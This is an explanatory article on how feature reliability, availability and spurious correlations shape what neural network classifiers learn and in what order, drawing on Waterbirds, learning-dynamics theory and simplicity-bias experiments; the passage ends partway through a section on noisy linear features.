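# How feature reliability and spurious correlation shape learning dynamics in neural networks

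## What feature reliability is and how it is measured

A neural network classifier learns from inputs labelled with the correct answer, and usually more than one property of an input predicts its label. For example, most photographs of ducks also show water. A network can reduce its training error by using either the duck or the water, but if it relies on the water, it may misclassify a duck in a forest. Which property it uses depends on how often each one agrees with the label and how easily the network can extract it. To study these two influences separately, researchers build datasets in which they control at least one of them.

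Waterbirds is a widely used dataset of this kind. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of one existing photo collection and pasting them onto landscapes from another. Each image is labelled "waterbird" or "landbird". In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of an ocean or a lake, and 95% of the landbirds appear in front of a forest. The rest appear on the other type of background.

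A *feature* is any property computable from the input that a network may use to predict the label. In the Waterbirds dataset, the bird is the *core feature*, which defines the task and still predicts the label when the background changes. The background is a *shortcut feature*, which often agrees with the label in training but may not elsewhere. Many papers call this a "spurious feature". Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, treat the two words as nearly synonymous, though "spurious" often suggests an accident of a badly built dataset and "shortcut" a feature that models learn easily.

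*Majority examples* are those on which the shortcut and the core feature agree, and *minority examples* are those on which they disagree. In Waterbirds, the majority examples are 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, and the minority examples are 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. These sizes come from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022), which matches them to the groups in the wrong order. Sagawa and colleagues report 56 waterbirds on land, which establishes the correct order.

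### Reliability and availability

The *reliability* of a feature is the probability that the feature's prediction agrees with the training label:

ρ = P(feature's prediction = label)

We write ρ_c for the reliability of the core feature and ρ_s for that of the shortcut. In Waterbirds, the shortcut is the background, which agrees with the label on 4,555 of 4,795 training images, so ρ_s = 0.95. For easier arithmetic, suppose a training set has 1,000 examples, half from each class, and the core feature agrees with the label on all of them while the shortcut agrees on 900.

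| Examples | Number | Core feature right | Shortcut right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Minority | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 1,000 (ρ_c = 1.0) | 900 (ρ_s = 0.9) |

A classifier that uses only the shortcut scores 90% on data like this. The 100 minority examples are the only evidence that the shortcut does not determine the label. Without them, ρ_s would be 1, and there would be no way to distinguish the two features using the data.

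When two classes are equally common, an uninformative feature has a reliability of ρ = 0.5, not 0, because it predicts the label no better than a coin flip. Papers use other names and scales for reliability. Hermann and colleagues call it predictivity. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) uses confounder strength λ, which equals ρ_s in its construction. If labels and predictions are coded as +1 and −1, their correlation coefficient is 2ρ − 1, so a reliability of 0.9 corresponds to a correlation of 0.8. A feature's reliability also depends on the dataset. In the Waterbirds test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so the background has a reliability of 0.5.

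When the core feature is imperfect, some reliance on the shortcut may be sensible, because each feature can be right where the other is wrong. Hermann and colleagues therefore define shortcut bias as reliance on the shortcut beyond that of a statistically optimal classifier.

*Availability* is how easily a network can extract and use a feature, regardless of how reliable the feature is. A network can rely on a sufficiently available feature over a more reliable one. Suppose the shortcut in the table is a coloured patch in the corner of the image, and we replace it with the parity of ten scattered pixels (whether an even or odd number of them are dark), which agrees with the label on the same 900 examples. The shortcut is just as reliable but less available. A single weighted sum of pixels can detect the patch, whereas computing parity requires all ten pixels together; if the pixels otherwise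 vary at random, any nine of them carry no information about the parity. Hermann and colleagues vary availability by amplification, which makes a feature larger or repeats it in the input, and by nesting, which hides it under layers of nonlinear transformation.

### Wrong labels and wrong inputs

*Label noise* is an error in the label, such as a clear picture of a landbird labelled "waterbird". Its rate η is the share of training labels that are wrong. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) distinguishes symmetric noise, which is equally likely to change a label to any of the other classes, from noise that depends on the class or on the individual example. *Feature noise* is an error in the input, such as a correctly labelled picture of a bird that is too blurred to recognise.

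Label noise and feature noise affect reliability differently. If 100 of the 1,000 labels in the table are flipped at random, the core feature agrees with only 900 labels, and ρ_c falls from 1.0 to 0.9. The shortcut loses about 90 of its 900 agreements and gains about 10 on minority examples whose labels have flipped, so ρ_s falls from 0.9 to 0.82. If the labels are left intact but the birds are blurred so that the core feature misreads 100 of them, ρ_c again falls to 0.9 but ρ_s stays at 0.9, so the core feature is no longer more reliable than the shortcut. *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (2024) describes feature noise as usually less harmful than label noise, but the feature noise it considers is adversarial attacks and missing values, so this judgement may not apply when two features compete.

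Waterbirds has both kinds of problem. Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022), in *MaskTune*, found landbirds labelled as waterbirds because of similar species names, and background images that already contained birds before another was pasted in. They corrected the labels and removed those images. On the cleaned data, an ordinary network reached 80.8% on its worst group, compared with the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues had reported. The cleaning may not explain all of that gain, because training details matter too. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, got 68.8% from ordinary training on the standard dataset. The figures also don't show how much each repair contributed, since both were made together. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025)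 reports three mislabelled species and attributes an odd result to them, in which two methods scored better on a deliberately shifted version of the data than on the original.

Feature errors and label errors are also handled differently in practice. In *Noisy Ostracods* (2024), a dataset of images of tiny crustaceans, cleaning usually meant deleting images with feature errors and relabelling those with label errors.

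### Why the order of learning matters

Training reduces a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the labels. If the two classes are coded as y = +1 and y = −1, and the sign of the output f(x) is the prediction, a common loss for one example is ln(1 + e^(−y·f(x))). This loss is 0.69 when the output is zero, approaches zero when the output is large and has the correct sign, and grows without limit when the output is large and has the wrong sign. Gradient descent computes how the average loss would change if each weight rose slightly, moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does this on a small random batch of examples at a time. Neither method distinguishes core features from shortcuts, so the network first learns whichever features lower the loss fastest.

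A network that has learned only the shortcut can reduce the average loss from 0.69 to 0.33 in the table of 1,000 examples. If training stops there, the network will not have learned the core feature. Sagawa and colleagues ran essentially this experiment on Waterbirds with a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection. After one pass through the training data, it scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on its worst group. After 300 passes, it scored 97.3% and 60.0%. The averages are so high because they weight the groups as they occur in training. The improvement on the worst group is what one would expect if the network learned the background first and the bird later.

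A small loss has a similar effect to stopping the run. The push that a single example gives to the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + e^(y·f(x))), which shrinks towards zero as the network becomes confidently right about that example. By the end of the long run, the network classified every training image correctly, including those from minority groups, and its training loss was close to zero. The remaining gradients were too small to do much to replace whatever mixture of bird, background and memorised detail the network had used to reach that loss.

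### Three measurements

A hypothetical network shows why one accuracy figure is not enough. Its last hidden layer has two units, c and s. Unit c outputs +1 or −1 according to the core feature, and unit s does the same for the shortcut. The network's output is 0.1c + 2s, which always has the same sign as s, so the network is right on 900 of the 1,000 examples.

*Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group of examples where the model does worst. For the invented network it is 0%, against an average of 90%. The measure is simple and still standard, but a low value does not prove that a shortcut caused the errors. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports gaps between groups even in balanced data with no obvious shortcut, because one group was harder for the model. Worst-group accuracy also depends on which examples are in the group. When *Mitigating Spurious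 Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* changed the mix of species within the Waterbirds minority group, the worst-group accuracy of one existing method dropped by about 34.7%.

*Feature use* is how much the network's output depends on a feature, measured on data where the other features carry no information. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained networks on inputs with an easy and a difficult feature, then tested the use of each feature on data where the other no longer predicted the label. Qiu and colleagues average the product of the feature's value and the network's prediction, both coded as +1 or −1, over data where the two features are independent. The result is 1 if the prediction and the feature always agree and 0 if they are unrelated. The invented network scores 1 for the shortcut and 0 for the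 core feature.

Deleting the shortcut is a different test from scrambling it. If s is set to zero, the invented network's output becomes 0.1c, which is always right because even a small weight on c determines the answer when no other term opposes it. Something similar happens on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of the data with 95% correlation and measured 73.8% accuracy on the worst group. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 93.7%. But a blank may itself resemble one of the shortcut's values. The same team worked with Dominoes images, which stack a handwritten 0 or 1 on top of a second picture, and warned that an empty top half may pass for a 1, since a 1 contains fewer white pixels than a 0.

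*Decodability* is how accurately a simple classifier can read a feature off the network's internal activations, whether or not the network uses it. The experimenter freezes the network, discards its last layer, and fits a new linear one (usually logistic regression) on examples in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. For the invented network, the new layer puts all its weight on c and scores 100% in every group. The network had already encoded the core feature, but its old last layer gave more weight to the shortcut. In real networks the effect is weaker but still large. Retraining the last layer raised the 68.8% that Izmailov and colleagues measured on Waterbirds to 91.1%. The measure is still used, for instance in *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), which compares the optimisers SGD and Adam.

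High decodability is evidence of learning only when compared with a baseline. Hermann and Lampinen could decode shape and texture from one layer of an untrained image network with over 60% accuracy, where guessing gives 4.3%. The Waterbirds networks had been pretrained on ImageNet and may have learned about birds there. Kirichenko and colleagues partly address this concern with networks that were not pretrained. On Dominoes images, the core feature was still decodable from these networks at shortcut reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.99. Analyses that focus on the largest patterns in the activations can instead underestimate what a network has learned. According to *Representation biases* (2025), features that a network learns first tend to take up more of its internal representation, so these analyses can miss other features that it uses.

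### Where the question came from

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) uses the term "shortcut learning" for a set of failures that other researchers had previously discussed as dataset bias or as the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do sums but took its cues from the questioner. In one case, a pneumonia detector did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but poorly on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and to predict pneumonia from that hospital's rate of the disease.

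They define a shortcut as a rule that works on the training examples and on new examples of the same kind, but fails when the conditions change. An overfitted rule already fails on the new examples, while the intended rule works in all three cases. In their toy example, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left of an image and moons in the other two corners. A small network trained on these images classified by position, and its accuracy fell to chance once position no longer predicted shape. Both features had a reliability of 1 in training, and The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, an article by three of the same researchers, points out that nothing in the training set-up gave a reason to expect the network to prefer shape.

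Research on *simplicity bias*, the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to learn simple functions before, or instead of, complex ones, examines why the network should prefer position. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) presented this tendency as a danger, though many researchers had considered it a virtue because simple rules often generalise well. When every feature predicted the label perfectly, the networks in its experiments relied only on the simplest one. Randomising that feature reduced their performance to chance, while randomising all the others did no harm. Kirichenko and colleagues later showed that the outcome depends heavily on whether the simple feature is perfectly predictive. On Dominoes images, a shortcut with reliability 1 left worst-group accuracy at 0%, but at 0.99 the networks learned the core feature well.

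Those experiments used artificial images because features are at least easy to name in images assembled from known parts. The field had no general and rigorous definition of a feature, as Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) observe in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. Researchers also disagreed on what makes a feature easy. Qiu and colleagues found that some papers counted the straight-line segments needed to separate the classes, while others used the amount of noise in each feature. They themselves used the time gradient-based training takes to learn the feature alone.

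## How reliability sets the speed at which a feature is learned

When a network learns only one feature, the time it takes also depends on how reliable that feature is. In very simple networks, one can calculate this dependence exactly.

### The first gradient step

Suppose that a label y is equally often +1 and −1, and that a feature z, which also takes the values +1 and −1, agrees with the label with probability ρ. The network receives this feature as the input x = αz, where α is the feature's size, such as the brightness of a coloured patch. The product yz is +1 when the feature and the label agree and −1 when they disagree, so its average is ρ − (1 − ρ), or 2ρ − 1. The average of yx is therefore

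E[yx] = α(2ρ − 1)

This correlation drives the first step of gradient descent. A linear classifier's output f is a weighted sum of its inputs. Under the loss ln(1 + e^(−y·f)), each example pushes the weight on x by an amount proportional to yx/(1 + e^(y·f)). If all the weights start at zero, f is zero at first, and the average push is proportional to E[yx]/2. This average is zero when ρ = 0.5 and negative when ρ is below 0.5, in which case the classifier learns to use the feature in reverse.

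A large, less reliable feature (α = 4, ρ = 0.75) can be learned faster than a small, reliable one (α = 1, ρ = 0.95). The large feature has a correlation of 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 and the small one 1 × 0.9 = 0.9, so the weight on the large feature grows more than twice as fast. Its effect on the output grows faster still, because the output multiplies the weight by the size of the input again. After one step, the two effects are in the ratio 8 to 0.9, and the classifier follows the less reliable feature whenever the two disagree.

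With longer training this reverses. If the two features' errors are independent, the loss is lowest when each feature contributes ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)) to the output, with the sign of z. That is 2.9 for the reliable feature and 1.1 for the other, so the fully trained classifier follows the reliable feature whenever they disagree. In this example, the features' sizes affect only how fast the classifier reaches these values.

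### Two layers in sequence

In a single-layer network trained on the squared error (y − f)², a feature's reliability ρ affects how much the network ends up using the feature but not how long the network takes to learn it. The weight w on a feature of size 1 changes at a rate proportional to (2ρ − 1) − w, so it covers half the distance to its final value of 2ρ − 1 in the same time for every ρ.

Adding a second layer makes the time needed to learn a feature depend on its reliability, even if both layers are linear and so the network can still compute only linear functions. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved this case in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. They used the singular value decomposition to split the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs in the training data into *modes*. Each mode pairs a pattern across the inputs with a pattern across the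 outputs, and its strength s measures the correlation between the two.

For each mode, the network has a weight a in the first layer and a weight b in the second, and it responds to the mode with strength u = ab. Gradient descent changes a at a rate proportional to b(s − ab), and b at a rate proportional to a(s − ab). If the two weights start out equal, these rates combine into one equation:

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

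Here τ is a time constant, the inverse of the step size. If u starts at a small value ε, the solution is

u(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/ε)

This curve is S-shaped. At first u hardly moves, because the gradient for each layer contains the other layer's weight, which is still tiny. Growth then speeds up as both weights rise, and slows down again as u approaches s. The network has half learned the mode at time

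t = (τ/2s) · ln(s/ε − 1)

It takes twice as long to come within ε of the final value. The logarithm changes slowly, so the learning time is roughly proportional to 1/s.

Saxe and colleagues assumed whitened inputs, rescaled to be uncorrelated and equal in size. For a single feature, this sets α = 1 and s = 2ρ − 1. If we keep the size α, the same steps give τ du/dt = 2u(s − α²u) with s = α(2ρ − 1). In the table, we apply this equation to four features with ε = 0.001. We assume that each feature has its own pair of weights and that the network learns it alone.

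| Reliability ρ | Size α | Strength s | Final effect on output (2ρ − 1) | Time until half learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.8τ |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.2τ |
| 0.55 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 23τ |
| 0.75 | 4 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.2τ |

Among features of equal size, the network learns the more reliable ones first, and a feature barely better than chance takes about six times as long as one with ρ = 0.95. But it learns the large feature with ρ = 0.75 before any of them. When that feature is half learned, the one with ρ = 0.95 has reached only about 1% of its final strength. In the single-layer classifier, both weights grew visibly from the first step. With two layers and small starting weights, growth is close to exponential, and a twofold difference in strength is enough for the network to learn the features at separate times.

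### When the solution fails

The plateau appears only if the starting weights are small. If ε is already half of s, the network starts with the mode half learned. If both weights start at zero, they never change, because that point is a *saddle*, where the gradient is zero although the loss could still fall in some direction.

Saxe and colleagues also assumed that the network's weights match the patterns of the modes from the beginning, so each mode develops independently. When the weights start out random, the modes compete until the weights match those patterns. Lampinen and Ganguli (2018) compared the two starting conditions in *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning*. Random weights delayed learning slightly with one hidden layer and much more with three, but the lowest test error was about the same.

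*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) gives a reason why the simplification causes so little error when the weights are small. From a small random start, the patterns line up first. The strengths then grow one after another, each at a time of about ln(1/ε)/(2s) in units of τ, which agrees with the formula above apart from the slowly changing logarithm. Between these times, the network behaves as if only the modes it has already learned existed.

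A third assumption, that each feature has its own path through the network, matters more for shortcuts. The separate times in the table depend on it, because modes are not the same as features. A fully connected linear network with a single output, such as "waterbird or landbird", has a correlation matrix with one row and therefore only one mode. This mode mixes all the features in proportion to E[yx], so the weights on the bird and the background would grow together. Even when each feature has its own path, two features that predict the same label share one error signal, so whichever the network learns first leaves less error for the other. The formulas are therefore most trustworthy early in training, when the output is still close to zero.

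### Noise and early stopping

Real training data also contain accidental correlations, which a network can learn. Lampinen and Ganguli worked out when this happens. They added random noise to the outputs of a "teacher" network with a few modes, then trained a "student" network on the result. The noise creates additional modes. With 100 inputs, 50 outputs and noise of a standard size, the strengths of these noise modes are spread across the range from 0.29 to 1.71.

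A teacher mode with strength below a threshold of 0.84 leaves no usable trace in the training data. The following figures come from applying Lampinen and Ganguli's equations to two stronger modes. "Match" is the overlap between the pattern in the noisy data and the teacher's true pattern, where 1 is perfect. The times again assume ε = 0.001.

| Mode | True strength | Strength in the noisy data | Match | Time until half learned |
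|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong teacher mode | 3 | 3.25 | 0.92 | 1.24τ |
| Weak teacher mode | 1 | 1.73 | 0.29 | 2.15τ |
| Strongest noise mode | – | 1.71 | – | 2.18τ |

A student that stops training at about 1.7τ has learned most of the strong mode and little of the noise. If it trains long enough to learn the weak mode, it learns the strongest noise at almost the same time, and the weak mode it learns has mostly the wrong pattern. Stopping early can therefore lower the test error. Networks also fit structured data faster than random data, because randomising the outputs spreads the signal over many weak modes, which take longer to learn.

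Early stopping is still a compromise, because gradient descent cannot adjust each mode separately. Once the student has fully learned the strong mode, that mode has an inflated strength of 3.25, but a strength of 2.75 would give the lowest test error. Lampinen and Ganguli describe a method that shrinks each mode's strength to its best value, and they prove that its test error is never higher than that of the best stopping time.

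The theory agreed closely with simulations of linear networks. Nonlinear networks went through similar stages but began to overfit sooner, especially when they were deep. Lampinen and Ganguli suggest that once a nonlinear network has learned a strong mode, noise can become attached to that mode, which is impossible in a linear network.

In the theory, the new data used to test the student come from the same teacher as the training data, so every strong mode is useful. But early stopping keeps whatever is strong in the training data, even if it is a shortcut. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues' result after one pass suggests that the strong mode is the background.

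### Do nonlinear networks follow the same order?

A single neuron with a curved (sigmoid) activation starts learning in the same way. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, showed that its weights first turn towards the difference between the average inputs of the two classes. For the feature x = αz, these averages are α(2ρ − 1) and −α(2ρ − 1), so their difference is proportional to the correlation from the first gradient step. The neuron then uses the covariance of the inputs (how they vary together within each class), and later higher-order statistics, which involve more than two inputs at a time. Its decision boundary remains a straight line throughout, so the neuron uses more complex information without computing a more complex function.

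Refinetti and colleagues' derivation does not carry over to deeper networks, so they tested those by experiment. They built simplified copies of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One copy kept only the average and covariance of each class and looked like coloured static. Two others, made by image generators, were increasingly realistic. The researchers trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on each copy and tested it on real photographs. For about the first 50 steps, the network trained on static did as well as one trained on the real images. The networks trained on the two generated copies did so for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps, respectively.

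The same pattern appeared in a network pretrained on ImageNet and in a vision transformer, so the order is less likely to come only from random starting weights or from one network design. However, the experiments used only one dataset.

Even if a network trained on static performs as well as one trained on photographs, the second network may still rely on different statistics. Belrose, Pope and colleagues therefore reversed the experiment in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), training networks on real images and testing them on artificial ones. In one test, they edited each image's pixel values so that their distribution matched that of another class. A dog edited to match the goldfish class still looks like a dog to a person, with slightly redder fur. Between roughly 16 and 4,096 training steps, the networks tended to assign the edited images to the class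 whose pixel statistics the images matched. This tendency was strongest at around 512 steps and later disappeared.

In a second test, Belrose and colleagues generated images that matched only the averages and covariances of each class. The networks' loss on these images fell early in training, then rose as the networks came to depend on finer structure. The loss of Pythia, a family of language models, similarly fell and then rose on text generated from the frequencies of single tokens and pairs of tokens. It fell again when the models had learned to infer these frequencies from the earlier text in each sequence.

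Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues had earlier measured, in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019), how much of a network's success a simpler classifier could account for. They took the information that the network's predictions give about the label and subtracted the part that remains once the simpler classifier's predictions are known.

On one CIFAR-10 task, separating the first five classes from the last five, a linear classifier accounted for 80% of the network's success once the network performed as well as the best linear classifier. A random classifier that was equally informative about the label accounted for only 31%, so similar accuracy alone doesn't explain the overlap. For later stages, Nakkiran and colleagues compared an 18-layer network with convolutional networks of two, four and six layers. The networks with more layers accounted for the 18-layer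 network's progress for longer, but the stages were less distinct with four and six layers. The number of layers may be a poor measure of complexity.

The networks also kept what they had learned early. Nakkiran and colleagues proved a version of this for a linear model with one shared feature of reliability ρ and a private input for nearly every example, which lets the model memorise its training set. Training from zero weights reaches 100% training accuracy, but the weight on the shared feature settles close to 2ρ − 1. Accuracy on new examples approaches ρ, the best possible. The result covers only this artificial case, where the private inputs are almost never active on new data.

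In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) studied individual features instead of whole classifiers. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs and extracted 10,000 features from its second-to-last layer, each a direction in activation space. They then estimated how well each feature could be decoded at every layer of the network. They counted a feature as simple if it could be decoded from the early layers onwards, and as complex if it could be decoded only near the end. Simple features included detectors for grass, sky and lines, while complex ones responded to ears and other structured shapes.

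Simple features dominated early in training, and complex ones emerged gradually. Complex features also tended to influence the network's decisions less. But the features that mattered most became readable at earlier layers as training went on, so part of the link between simplicity and importance may result from training. The complexity score can also be too high if the network computes a feature in a nonlinear form before making it linearly readable. Fel and colleagues studied only one network.

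These experiments provide good evidence that networks learn simple features before complex ones on natural images. They provide much less evidence about how reliability affects learning, because none of them controlled it. Networks may learn colour before ears because colour is easier to extract, because it is a stronger cue to many ImageNet classes, or both.

### Recent theory of stepwise learning

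Theorists have tried to extend the two-layer linear solution to nonlinear networks. Most of them describe a network with small starting weights that stays near one saddle point for a long time, escapes quickly, and then slows down near the next. The loss curve therefore has long plateaus separated by sudden drops, and each drop corresponds to a new feature. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) presents a framework that predicts the order, timing and size of these drops in two-layer networks. The framework also explains the order in which networks acquire different frequencies when they learn modular arithmetic (addition on a clock face).

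*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) covers two-layer nonlinear networks in the case where no single input correlates with the label y but pairs of inputs do. The average of y times an input is then zero, so learning depends instead on the averages of y times the product of two inputs, which form a matrix. The network learns the directions of this matrix from strongest to weakest, with a delay of about ln(d)/λ before each one, where d is the number of inputs and λ is the strength of the direction. Suppose the feature is whether two pixels match, and it agrees with the label with probability ρ. If the pixels are coded as +1 and −1, the strongest direction has λ = 2ρ − 1. The factor 2ρ − 1 therefore determines the learning speed here too, even though a linear classifier could not detect the feature.

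The theory is far less complete for deep nonlinear networks. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) analyses the first escape from the starting plateau in networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. It notes that earlier proofs for deep nonlinear networks all relied on an equivalence to linear ones. Experiments have shown several successive plateaus in deep ReLU networks, but *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes a proof covering all of training as an open problem.

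### Where order and reliability come apart

Even when features are equal in size, a network may learn a less reliable one first if the more reliable rule combines several inputs. In *From simple to complex*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 87 people and small neural networks sort eight cartoon bees into good and bad. The bees differed in wing length, body pattern and number of legs, which the networks received as inputs of equal size. A rule based on one of these features, such as "short wings are good", was right more often than chance but not always. The full rule combined several features and was always right, giving it a reliability of 1. Both the people and the networks learned the bees that fitted the one-feature rules sooner than the exceptions.

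*SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) proposes a measure of this kind of difficulty called the *leap*. It is the largest number of new inputs that a network must combine at once to find further correlation with the label, given the inputs it has already learned to use. With inputs of +1 and −1, the product x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 3, because no single input or pair of inputs correlates with it. The sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1, because the network can learn x₁ first, which makes x₂ useful, which then makes x₃ useful. Here, learning the easier features helps the network learn the harder ones.

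The paper conjectures that training time grows as a power of the number of inputs d, with an exponent proportional to the leap. It proves this for a representative class of functions learned by two-layer networks on Gaussian inputs, with some technical restrictions on SGD. If the conjecture is right, higher reliability can offset very little of the difficulty caused by a larger leap. Raising ρ from 0.6 to 1 multiplies 2ρ − 1 by five, whereas a larger leap multiplies the training time by a power of d, and d may be in the thousands for an image. The ten-pixel parity from the previous section has a leap of 10, so a network would learn almost any moderately reliable patch of colour before it.

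The training method can also change the order in which features are learned. Sharpness-aware minimisation computes each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher, to steer the network away from solutions that small changes in the weights would spoil. *Minor First, Major Last* (2026) studies this method in a linear classifier in which each feature has its own path through the layers. Early in training, the method amplifies the weak features relatively more, and it only gradually shifts towards the strong ones. Plain gradient descent does not show this effect in the same classifier.

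## When an easy feature beats a more reliable one

Networks learn large or simple features sooner, so they may come to depend on one of them even when the training data contain a more reliable feature. Testing this requires two features of known reliability, one easier to extract than the other. Hermann and Lampinen built such a dataset from strings of 32 bits. The first 16 bits carried an easy feature, which a single layer can compute. The other 16 carried a difficult feature based on exclusive-or (XOR), which gives 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. Computing an XOR takes at least one hidden layer, and no single bit correlates with it, so the first gradient step does not push the network towards it.

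The researchers trained a five-layer network on 256 examples and measured how much it used each feature. The difficult feature always had a reliability of 0.9, while the easy feature's reliability ranged from 0.5 to 1. When the easy feature was little better than chance, the network relied on the difficult one, which shows that it had enough capacity and data to learn an XOR. The network relied more on the easy feature as that feature became more reliable, and already preferred it at a reliability of 0.8, when the difficult feature was still more reliable.

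This preference lowers accuracy, because a classifier that followed the difficult feature would score 90%, compared with 80% for one that followed the easy feature. If the two features err independently, they disagree on 26% of examples at these reliabilities, and the difficult feature is right in 69% of those cases. The exact point of the switch is uncertain because there were only five runs per setting and the published curves are straight-line fits.

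### Predicting the preference before training

Hermann and Lampinen suspected that a network learns to rely on features it encodes before training. They tested this on images of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours, using ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older convolutional network. In the untrained networks, colour was the easiest feature to decode, followed by shape and then texture. A linear decoder could read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of the untrained AlexNet.

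The researchers then trained networks on images in which two features both predicted the label perfectly. After training, colour was more decodable than shape when those two were paired, and shape was more decodable than texture when those two were paired. In both cases, the same feature had been more decodable before training. The bit strings fit this pattern, since the easy feature was also more decodable in the untrained network.

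Decoding features from an untrained network is a low-compute way to guess which one training will favour, but the evidence for it is limited. The image experiments tested only two pairs of features, and random guessing would have predicted both outcomes correctly a quarter of the time. They also measured how well each feature could be decoded after training, which can differ from how much the network uses it.

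The order of colour, then shape, then texture is not a general ranking. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify objects by texture rather than shape, the opposite of what happened with the artificial images. Texture may be the more reliable cue in ImageNet, where nobody has controlled reliability. It may also be more available there, because availability depends on how an image displays a feature. For example, a shape in the artificial images could extend over 128 × 128 pixels.

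### Exclusive reliance on the simplest feature

In the bit-string experiment, reliance shifted gradually from one feature to the other. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, by a team at Microsoft Research, makes the stronger claim that a network may use the simplest feature and ignore all the others. Each feature in the team's data is a single number. In a *linear* feature, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples between −1 and −0.1, so one threshold separates them. In a *slab* feature, the two classes occupy alternating intervals, so separating them takes four thresholds for five intervals and six for seven. The team measured a feature's complexity by the number of thresholds it requires.

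The slabs are also hard for a reason that the count does not capture. Their intervals are symmetric about zero, so both classes have the same average and a slab provides no signal at the first gradient step. The team also chose the proportions in the five- and seven-interval slabs so that both classes have the same variance. In those slabs, only higher-order statistics carry information about the label, and Refinetti and colleagues found that networks use these last.

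One dataset had 50 features, one linear and 49 five-interval slabs, each with a reliability of 1. The team mixed the features with a random rotation, so no single input corresponded to one feature. Randomising all 49 slabs did not even change the distribution of the networks' output scores. The linear feature still dominated with 249 slabs and with different optimisers. When the team removed the linear feature, the same kinds of network learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy.

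The team also proved a version of the claim for a network with one hidden layer. In the proof's data, one input, the linear one, equals the label. A second input is a three-interval slab, which is 0 for negative examples and randomly +1 or −1 for positive ones. The other inputs are noise. With d inputs in total, training makes the weights on the linear input larger than those on the slab by a factor of roughly √d and brings the test error close to zero. The number of training steps needed does not grow with d, and the slab weights barely move from their starting values. The proof uses the hinge loss, which is zero for any example classified correctly by a fixed margin. Once the linear input brings the examples to that margin, no error remains to train the slab weights. The theorem does not cover a linear feature that is sometimes wrong.

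Morwani and colleagues later rigorously defined features for networks with one hidden layer and showed, without relying on a particular artificial dataset, that these networks have a simplicity bias.

The Microsoft team also ran a test closer to real images, stacking handwritten MNIST digits on top of CIFAR-10 photographs. One class showed a 0 above a car, and the other a 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks learned to classify these composites almost perfectly. The team then scored how well each network ranked positive examples above negative ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Randomising the photographs left this score at 1.00, while randomising the digits reduced it to between 0.50 and 0.53. Two other choices of digits and photographs gave the same result. The photographs were also a good guide to the class, since one of the four networks reached 95.4% accuracy on them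 alone. But the digits were easier to learn and at least as reliable, so this experiment does not test whether networks prefer an easy feature to a more reliable one.

Other training methods can make a network learn more from the photographs. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) applied a method based on the singular values of a network's weight matrices over several rounds of training. The middle layers of networks from late rounds encoded much more information about the CIFAR-10 images than those of networks from early rounds. But in a further image-classification test on data unlike the training set, ensembles trained with this method did no better than ensembles of networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

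### When the simple feature is sometimes wrong

The Microsoft team tested an easy feature against more reliable ones in a variant with a noisy linear feature. For 10% of examples, the linear feature takes a random value between −0.1 and 0.1, regardless of the label. The best threshold classifies half of these correctly, so the feature has a reliability of 0.95. The other 49 features are seven-interval slabs, each with a reliability of 1.

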